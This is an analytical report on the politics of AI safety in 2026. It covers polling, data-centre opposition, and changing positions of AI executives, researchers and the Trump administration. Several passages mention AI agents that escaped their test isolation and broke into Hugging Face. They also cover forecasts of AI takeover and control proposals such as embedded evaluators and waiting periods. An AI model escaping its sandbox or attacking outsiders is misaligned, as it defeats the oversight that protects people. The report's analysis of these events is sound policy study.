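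Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as their anger about energy prices. Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly calls them a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future, including inequality and the power of technology billionaires. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives this view some support, finding that voters who think AI does more harm than good also oppose data centres in their community. But the two attitudes may go together without one causing the other.

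The alliance could also be easy to break, because a company can offer residents something they want without accepting any of the oversight that national groups are seeking. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes a poll that asked supporters of a local data centre whether they would still want it if it raised household costs. At $5 a month nearly a third changed their minds, and at $50 only a third remained in favour. People who care this much about bills might accept a data centre if its owner promised to pay for the extra power. However, opponents could be harder to sway than these supporters were, and cheap electricity would not replace lost water or quiet.

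### What the polls asked

Pollsters have found widespread unease about AI, but its extent depends on the question. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 percent of Americans said AI was bad for society. When asked about its effect on them personally, 50 percent said it was good and 49 percent said it was bad. These answers are compatible, since someone may like using a chatbot and still expect AI to put other people out of work.

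Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* found the same gap a year earlier, when half of voters called AI good for daily life and 37 percent called it good for society. Advocates on either side could quote only the result that supports their position from each poll.

A poll's sponsor also matters. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, shortly before publishing its superintelligence statement. It reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. FLI campaigns for the policy that most respondents chose, and few people would reject a condition like "proven safe". Pew Research Center, which takes no position on AI law, had asked over 5,000 adults that June how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily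 life. Half were more concerned than excited, and one in ten were more excited than concerned. Pew's result supports FLI's claim that enthusiasm is rare, but it can't confirm FLI's claim of a majority for prohibition, because Pew didn't ask about policy.

| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2025, 5,023 adults | Whether more AI in daily life makes people concerned or excited | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
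| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Fox News | November 2025, 1,005 registered voters | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 37% good |
| Fox News, reported by FiftyPlusOne | January 2026, voters | Whether AI is moving too fast | 59% too fast, 33% about right, 6% too slow |
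| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026, adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |
| NBC News exit poll | November 2026, midterm voters | Whether AI will harm society more than help it | Two-thirds more harm |
| NBC News exit poll | November 2026, midterm voters | How much data centres mattered to their vote | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |

When the ABC poll asked about particular dangers, about three-quarters of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems, 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. That third represents far more people than the few hundred who march about extinction, but a campaign that talks only about extinction still starts with a minority of the public.

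### Support and salience

Pollsters distinguish what people think of an issue from its salience, meaning how much it matters to them when they vote. People can tell a pollster that the government should regulate AI without having to give up anything else for it. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, described the difference earlier in 2026, in an article mirrored on the site techyes. More than 60 percent of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that the government should regulate AI and that development should slow down. But when Ipsos asked people what was on their minds, AI and data centres did not rise to the top of the list.

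By November, voters clearly cared more about the issue. The widely quoted figure of 56 percent is the sum of two results from the NBC exit poll, 23 and 33 percent. Truthout says the question covered data centres and AI together, while Nazzaro and Frazin say it covered only data centres. If the second description is right, we can infer little from the figure about support for audits or incident reports. Voters could also call several issues "major", and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher.

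The issue's limited effect on voting is clearest among Republicans. According to CBS News, most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area, and most still voted for Republican candidates. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. But a survey taken at one time cannot show that data centres changed anyone's vote, since people may also adopt the views of candidates they already like. Even so, a legislator who approves an unpopular data centre probably has more to fear from voters than one who votes against a yearly audit of AI developers.

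## How the heads of AI companies changed position

Company heads do not stand for election, so they probably worry less about angry voters than about investors, regulators or researchers who resign. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all taken positions on AI risk long before they endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026, and some of those positions are hard to reconcile. The costly-signal test helps show how seriously to take each man's latest position.

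### Sam Altman and OpenAI

Altman's company, OpenAI, was discussing limits on AI before most politicians were. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, it promised to act as if the risks were existential, though it thought stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. It also suggested that the leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. FLI quoted that passage in its pause letter a month later and said the time had come.

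In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety rules. Later that month, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, he and two colleagues, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and raised the possibility of an annual limit on the growth of their capabilities. These proposals put no constraint on OpenAI at the time, because Congress was nowhere near passing such a law.

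Altman and Brockman defended OpenAI's record in May 2024, after Jan Leike resigned. In a statement reprinted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they accepted that meeting a safety standard might delay releases. That August, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier models.

By May 2025 Altman had reversed his position on licensing. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI, and asked for a light federal framework. He was asking a Republican Senate for fewer duties on his own company, so the testimony seems to have carried little risk for him.

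OpenAI changed position again on 9 September 2026. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. The company wanted common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that it also wanted evaluation "gates" before release. A gate controlled by a government agency would come close to the prior approval that Altman had opposed 16 months earlier.

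The same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, a report from the news agency AFP, says the company had previously lobbied against some of them. But the endorsements committed OpenAI to less than they appear to. Governor Newsom signed two of the bills that day, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that one of these creates a way to approve independent assessors but does not require any developer to hire one. OpenAI's statement also did not name a federal bill.

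Three days later Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". He gave details on 14 September, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors. OpenAI had begun to write "safety cases" (arguments that a system is safe enough) before large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Earlier safety policies had concentrated on finished models.

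That month OpenAI also accepted what it calls a "real competitive cost" when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for security work. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. Some of this was probably unavoidable repair work, as with the earlier delay to its training runs.

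On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, even if it behaves exactly as its makers intend, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would mainly concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

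OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it has decided to publish its own progress on perplexity even though rivals could learn from it. But perplexity mostly reflects what a model learns in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without improving its perplexity, and OpenAI's models were able to break into Hugging Face because of their skill as agents.

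| Date | Government approval | State law | Pacing | What OpenAI did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Wanted an agency to license the most capable models | Spoke mainly about federal and international rules | Open to a yearly limit on capability growth | Had released GPT-4 in March; Altman did not sign the pause letter |
| May 2025 | Opposed approval before release | Wanted one light federal framework | Stressed keeping America's lead | Had opposed SB 1047 the previous August |
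| September 2026 | Wanted mandatory testing and independent assessment, with gates before release | Backed four California bills and promised to support state laws until Congress acts | Agreed to slow down without stopping | Released GPT-6 Astra, then paused some training and evaluation |
| November 2026 | Wanted developers to prove safeguards before each threshold | No new position | Wanted limits on how far AI may exceed people | Decided to publish its perplexity progress |

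Altman's position in late 2026 is closer to what he said in 2023 than to his 2025 testimony. The simplest explanation is that his position changes with Washington's mood, though in 2023 he only proposed limits, and by 2026 his company had stopped some of its work. Altman wrote that limiting AI was "not a natural position for me", which is believable because he had spent years arguing for faster progress.

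His November proposal resembles the conditional prohibition in FLI's superintelligence statement, which he did not sign. He and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. But OpenAI has not said who would decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, and FLI's statement has a similar gap.

### Dario Amodei and Anthropic before September 2026

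Amodei had supported some regulation for years, and his demands grew stricter in several steps during 2026. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047. After Wiener made many of them, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, and Anthropic backed SB 53. Opposing the moratorium was riskier than the position Altman took that spring because it put Amodei at odds with the White House.

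Anthropic has also held models back. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said the company had delayed the first version of Claude, its AI model, by about six months. In October 2026 he wrote that it had withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

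Anthropic has been less reliable in keeping its promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised not to release a model it found too dangerous in testing until it had adequate safeguards, and to define each level of risk before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without the promised full definition of the fourth. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level.

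In February 2026, seven months before its chief executive called for pacing, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. That promise was the one most likely to make the company slow down alone. In June it said it would slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company, points out that one rival's refusal would release Anthropic from the June pledge.

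Amodei's essays from the first half of the year show his views moving the other way. In January, he complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) about people who called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his view at the time that transparency legislation was "the right place to start". On 10 June, a month before the intrusion at Hugging Face, he compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted compulsory testing, and for the authorities to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

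### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps.

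1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

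Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act independently to any serious degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he thinks even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable argument about research, but he also values the time that pacing would give the public to decide how to use AI, and a pause in 2023 would have given them that time too.

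Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Companies normally control what an assessor sees, but an evaluator who works there every day could notice a problem that nobody had thought to disclose.

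By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. A company could protect its secrets and still let evaluators publish safety findings, but at present the company decides what counts as a secret and what counts as a safety finding.

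### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail.

1. Developers assess risks before they start training a frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or an outside body that it licenses, tests and audits the models. The authorities can stop a model's release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
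3. Developers admit embedded evaluators.
4. After a large advance in capability, a developer waits about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. An agency can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

Together these would include almost every domestic demand on the ladder below a pause, since an agency that can stop training has much of the power of a licensing body. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone, including China, because his answer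 would show how much of his objection is about rivals.

The waiting period is the newest idea. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement and the successor does the same. If each model can start work on the next one as soon as its own training ends, people may have no time to examine the finished model first. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A developer could presumably keep using its older models for research during the wait, so the rule would slow the process without halting it.

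Anthropic is testing a weaker version on itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, but Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and research on monitoring an agent may well make the agent more useful too.

Anthropic's larger sacrifice was to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It was also moving well over a hundred technical staff to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that no incident had caused the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very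 substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule, so nobody can verify the delay. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November. But it had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. How much Anthropic lost by the delay will be clearer if its next model arrives noticeably later than its rivals' models.

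### Elon Musk

Musk announced xAI in July 2023, four months after he signed the pause letter. This looks hypocritical, though he could have thought that he should have his own laboratory if nobody else was going to stop. In August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047. The bill could have worked against his own company, because xAI was building models large enough for it to cover.

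Then xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. That law was not mainly about catastrophic risks, so someone who feared a catastrophe could support SB 1047 and oppose the Colorado law without contradiction. xAI made a similar distinction when it signed only the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice. Musk seems willing to accept rules about catastrophic risk but hostile to most others.

Musk endorsed Amodei's essay with only the words "Dario is right" and, unlike Altman, made no promise, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s warning*. Anthropic is also a major customer for Musk's data centres, according to International Business Times. This gave him a reason to be friendly, but a customer that trains models more slowly may buy less computing power, so his statement is weak evidence either way.

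### Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg

Hassabis has probably changed least. He had been signing statements on AI safety since 2015, so his support for Amodei's proposal was no surprise. He runs Google's AI laboratory but not Google, which limits what he can promise. Freedom Bunker reports that the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, and quotes a Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, saying in September that it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement. Pacing is compatible with releasing models if a company has tested them properly. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. But both also announced pauses or delays, which are stronger evidence than Hassabis's endorsement.

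Zuckerberg was the main dissenter. Meta had signed neither the extinction statement nor the European Code of Practice, but for years he disagreed with the other laboratories mostly about openness. In 2024 he argued that releasing model weights made AI safer. A year later he too had become more cautious, writing that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly as they approached superintelligence. But he did not join the call for the whole industry to slow down. Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, and a general slowdown might have kept it behind.

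### Why they changed

If new evidence changed their minds, their new positions should come after the alarming events, and their proposals should address what went wrong. The calls for pacing fit this pattern well. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype, so a law that covered only released models might have missed it. Altman's safety cases and Amodei's risk assessments both apply during development. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents had also attacked outsiders, which may be why the two companies moved further than Google or Meta.

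The July incidents cannot fully explain the change, because Amodei had already asked for power to block dangerous models on 10 June. The automation of AI research probably mattered as much. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that on 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution" and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily. He wrote this two days before Jacob Coxon resigned and six days before Amodei's essay. Another essay by Pachocki, on 22 November, supplied much of the basis for Altman and Brockman's proposal, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, so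 OpenAI was doing more than copying Anthropic.

A company seeking a competitive advantage would ask for rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, and it would avoid slowing down alone. The timing is some evidence of this motive. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead when they called for pacing, so a general slowdown would have helped to preserve their lead. But OpenAI wanted its proposed rules to cover only the few companies building the most powerful models, including its main competitors. Amodei's waiting period would mostly restrain whichever company had just moved ahead, while the others caught up. Anthropic also delayed its own training while Google continued to release models, which is hard to explain as an attempt to hold Google back.

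A company that feared lawsuits or harsher laws would seek a federal law that overrode state rules and protected anyone who complied from being sued. Amodei asked for neither. In passages that thezvi quotes, he wrote that federal law should primarily be a floor and that obeying it "should not protect AI companies from liability". Such fear is a better explanation for OpenAI's position. Its agents had broken into another company, and the bill pending in Congress already included yearly audits. OpenAI had long preferred federal law to state law, and Brockman had helped to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes supporters of state AI laws. Anthropic had given money to Public First, which opposes that super PAC. A moderate federal law would suit OpenAI much better than the ban that Senator Sanders wants. The essays of 30 November also came four weeks after Democrats won Congress, when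 any company might have thought it wise to propose its own terms. But the election cannot explain what happened in September, before anyone knew the result.

Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to UA.News. Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days later, too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold its shares, which weakens the obvious suspicion that the essay was public relations. The prospectus had already listed the training delay among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning the essay came out, but acknowledges that the essay may not have caused this, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

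The motives behind the September essay are easier to question, since Anthropic was already preparing for the flotation and may well have wanted investors to see it as the responsible company. But the flotation does not explain why the others agreed. Altman said on the day of the essay that OpenAI would not float in 2026. This was a small concession, because his finance chief had already told staff that a listing might come in 2027 at the earliest. Musk and Hassabis had no obvious reason to help a competitor sell shares.

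It is also hard to tell sincere belief from good publicity in Anthropic's case. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a company gains recruits and customers by behaving responsibly and its rivals copy it to keep up. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice attracted them. If the strategy works, Anthropic should benefit from its sacrifices, so a benefit does not show that he is insincere, but a sacrifice that brought no benefit would be better evidence of what he believes.

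New evidence best explains the timing and content of the September proposals, though fear of harsher laws probably also contributed at OpenAI. The explanations lead to different predictions about 2027.

- If new evidence is driving Anthropic, it should delay training again in January if its security is still inadequate, even if a rival has just released a better model.
- If it wants a competitive advantage, it should abandon the 14-day wait when it falls behind, and lose interest in a legal wait that restrains the leader most.
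- If OpenAI mainly fears harsher laws, it should lobby for preemption or protection from lawsuits once a strict bill looks likely to pass, and talk less about mandatory rules if the threat recedes.
- If publicity is the main motive, both companies should keep making announcements but resist letting evaluators confirm training dates or publish embarrassing findings.

Trahan's revised bill could be an early test because it follows Amodei's recommendation on state law. If she reintroduces it in January on those terms, OpenAI will have to decide whether to endorse a specific federal bill that leaves stronger state laws in place.

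## How scientists, politicians and religious leaders changed position

Amodei and Altman have companies to protect, so readers have to guess how much their business interests shape their opinions. Professors and popes have less money at stake, but their changes of position can also be misread. One person may have changed their mind, another may hold the same belief but now have more to gain from acting on it, and a third may have repeated the same view for years before journalists reported it as news.

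### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. All three worked on neural networks, the method behind today's AI. Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). Before 2023, neither Bengio nor Hinton treated human extinction as a practical problem.

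Hinton worried about autonomous weapons and fake news, but told The Spectator, in *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, that he had "kind of ignored the existential threat". He had assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, and was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, explained to him why a joke was funny. He also came to think that digital minds have an advantage over biological ones. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he pointed out that many copies of a model can run at once and share whatever one of them learns, while a person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it to the next person slowly. In a May 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views.

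Bengio gave a fuller account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, written within months of his change of mind. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI and followed the argument, but he did not change his work because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its mistakes at first, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then reasoned even better, though its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He had been working for two years on a way to make neural networks reason, so his own research might close the remaining gap. After reading more about safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an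 AI agent controllable.

Hinton and Bengio are the clearest case of changed belief among the people described here. Both changed position soon after seeing systems that surprised them, and both had to accept that their life's work might do great harm. In an October 2026 letter to AI researchers, published by Transformer, Bengio (2026) admitted to years of "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Hinton gave up less by resigning from Google than a younger man would have, since he was 75 and gave his age as one of the reasons. Bengio has since benefited from his warnings. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany in September 2026, as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports. But the money came more than three years after he changed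 his mind.

### What they ask for now

In May 2023 Hinton had no solution. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI, but naive to expect it while companies and countries were competing. By September 2026 he wanted an independent state body to test AI systems before release, as regulators test medicines, and safety rules agreed between the United States and China. Charter97's *Что, по мнению «крестного отца ИИ», должно сделать человечество?* (2026), a translation from The Atlantic, adds that he does not want to stop AI development completely. Earlier in September, CNews' *«Крестный отец ИИ» призвал запретить сверхмощные нейросети* (2026) reported that he had called for a ban on extremely powerful systems. The two reports are compatible if the ban covers only superintelligence, as it does in the 2025 statement he signed.

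Hinton's warnings have also become more urgent. After a private briefing for members of Congress on 16 September, he said they had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). In November he heard Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, suggest that AI could take control within 18 months. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) quotes Hinton calling this terrifying and promising to tell a group of government leaders that Friday. He attended an informal meeting of European Union leaders in Dublin that day, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026).

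The probabilities behind such warnings are rough estimates. In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 percent over three years. By November, he was comparing the chance of a takeover to a coin toss if laboratories build as fast as they can. In December 2024, Hinton gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years. He says that numbers like these express an expert's intuition.

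Bengio's demands are stricter. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, he called for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, reports of every security incident, and international agreements. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to deploy. Hinton describes a check before release, which could have come too late in the Hugging Face attack because the prototype involved was unreleased.

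### LeCun, and the rest of the field

LeCun saw the same systems and did not change his position. He thinks language models understand too little about the physical world, and plan too badly, to reach human-level intelligence by getting bigger. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safer as they improve it, much as they did with jet engines. He favors regulating products but not research, and he fears that restrictions on open models would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. In late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds a different kind of AI. This gives him a financial stake in being right about language models, but he had made the same arguments for years before he founded the company.

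LeCun could be right about language models and still underestimate them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and found a gap in their isolation, which did not require human-level intelligence or a desire for power. He blames such escapes on poor engineering, which is partly fair, but poor engineering is also a reason to have somebody inspect the work.

Bengio uses a story from 1939 to explain why colleagues with the same evidence disagree. The physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Some of the argument about AI is likewise about how to act on a modest probability. LeCun also disputes the probability itself, which he thinks is tiny.

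Surveys suggest that none of the three is quite typical. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. The median respondent gave about a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10 percent or more. So Hinton is more worried than the median researcher, but many others share his concern. Only about 15 percent of the people approached replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to do so.

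Most researchers agreed with LeCun on the technical question, at least until recently. For a report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether scaling up current methods would produce AI as capable as people. About three-quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Both surveys predate the models and incidents of 2026, and neither is evidence that researchers support licensing or a ban.

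### The Trump administration

On his first day back in office, President Trump repealed Biden's AI order, and his administration stopped requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He added that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules serve the public or the company. In December 2025 Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

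In mid-2026, the same administration put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. Citing a Politico report, Constantin (2026) writes in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda were soon calling this improvised regime worse than anything Biden had proposed.

Three months later, the companies asked for a slowdown and Trump refused. At his golf resort in Ireland on 13 September, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*). He also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

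On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, agreeing to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress. Trump called it "almost a constitution" and "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Biden had also obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, with specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. The new accord has no such guidelines, as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told the Associated Press in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times.

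Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Its members include a senior Pentagon official and the heads of the FTC and the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what role the government should play. Clayton had already rejected a pause, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026).

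Trump has been willing to discuss AI with China. After he met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, which Beijing called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. These talks could make a slowdown easier to negotiate later, but neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

Trump could have done most of this without changing his mind. He has resisted rules that would bind companies, or him, in advance, and kept the power to intervene case by case. Export controls, a managed launch and an unenforceable accord all let a president be strict with one company and lenient with another. So does the investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others by the FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the new force.

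Some evidence counts against the explanation from executive discretion. The White House asked Congress for a light national standard in March 2026, so it doesn't object to every statute. The administration has also probably changed its view of the danger to national security, since officials would not have restricted frontier models they thought were harmless. A better test would be a bill giving an independent agency the power to stop a training run, because if Trump signed it, the explanation would be wrong.

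### Why party is a poor guide

Some of the politicians who disagree most with Trump on AI are Republicans. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who proposed AI licensing with a Democrat in 2023, has since joined Democrats on bills that would require testing of advanced models before release, make employers report layoffs caused by AI, and keep chatbot companions away from minors. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called federal preemption of state AI laws a subsidy to Big Tech in November 2025 and then proposed state rules on chatbots and data centres. Steve Bannon, who holds no office but whose broadcasts reach many of Trump's keenest supporters, attacks AI companies as an unaccountable elite.

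| Who | What they seem to fear most | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, Clayton | China getting ahead | Voluntary promises, intervention case by case |
| Hawley | Lost jobs, harm to children | Testing before release, limits on chatbots |
| DeSantis | Federal power over states, harm to children | State laws |
| Bannon | Technology companies with too much power | A prohibition on superintelligence |
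| Sanders, Casar | Concentrated wealth, lost jobs | Limits on data centres and on AI companies |
| Newsom | Driving the industry away, federal interference | Disclosure rules that companies can live with |

Hawley might well vote for the same bill as Senator Bernie Sanders, who also talks about workers and children, but he might not vote with Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who distrusts most kinds of federal power. In September Paul blocked a bill from another Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, that was meant to stop AI agents from escaping human control. Kennedy had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, so one objection was enough to block it.

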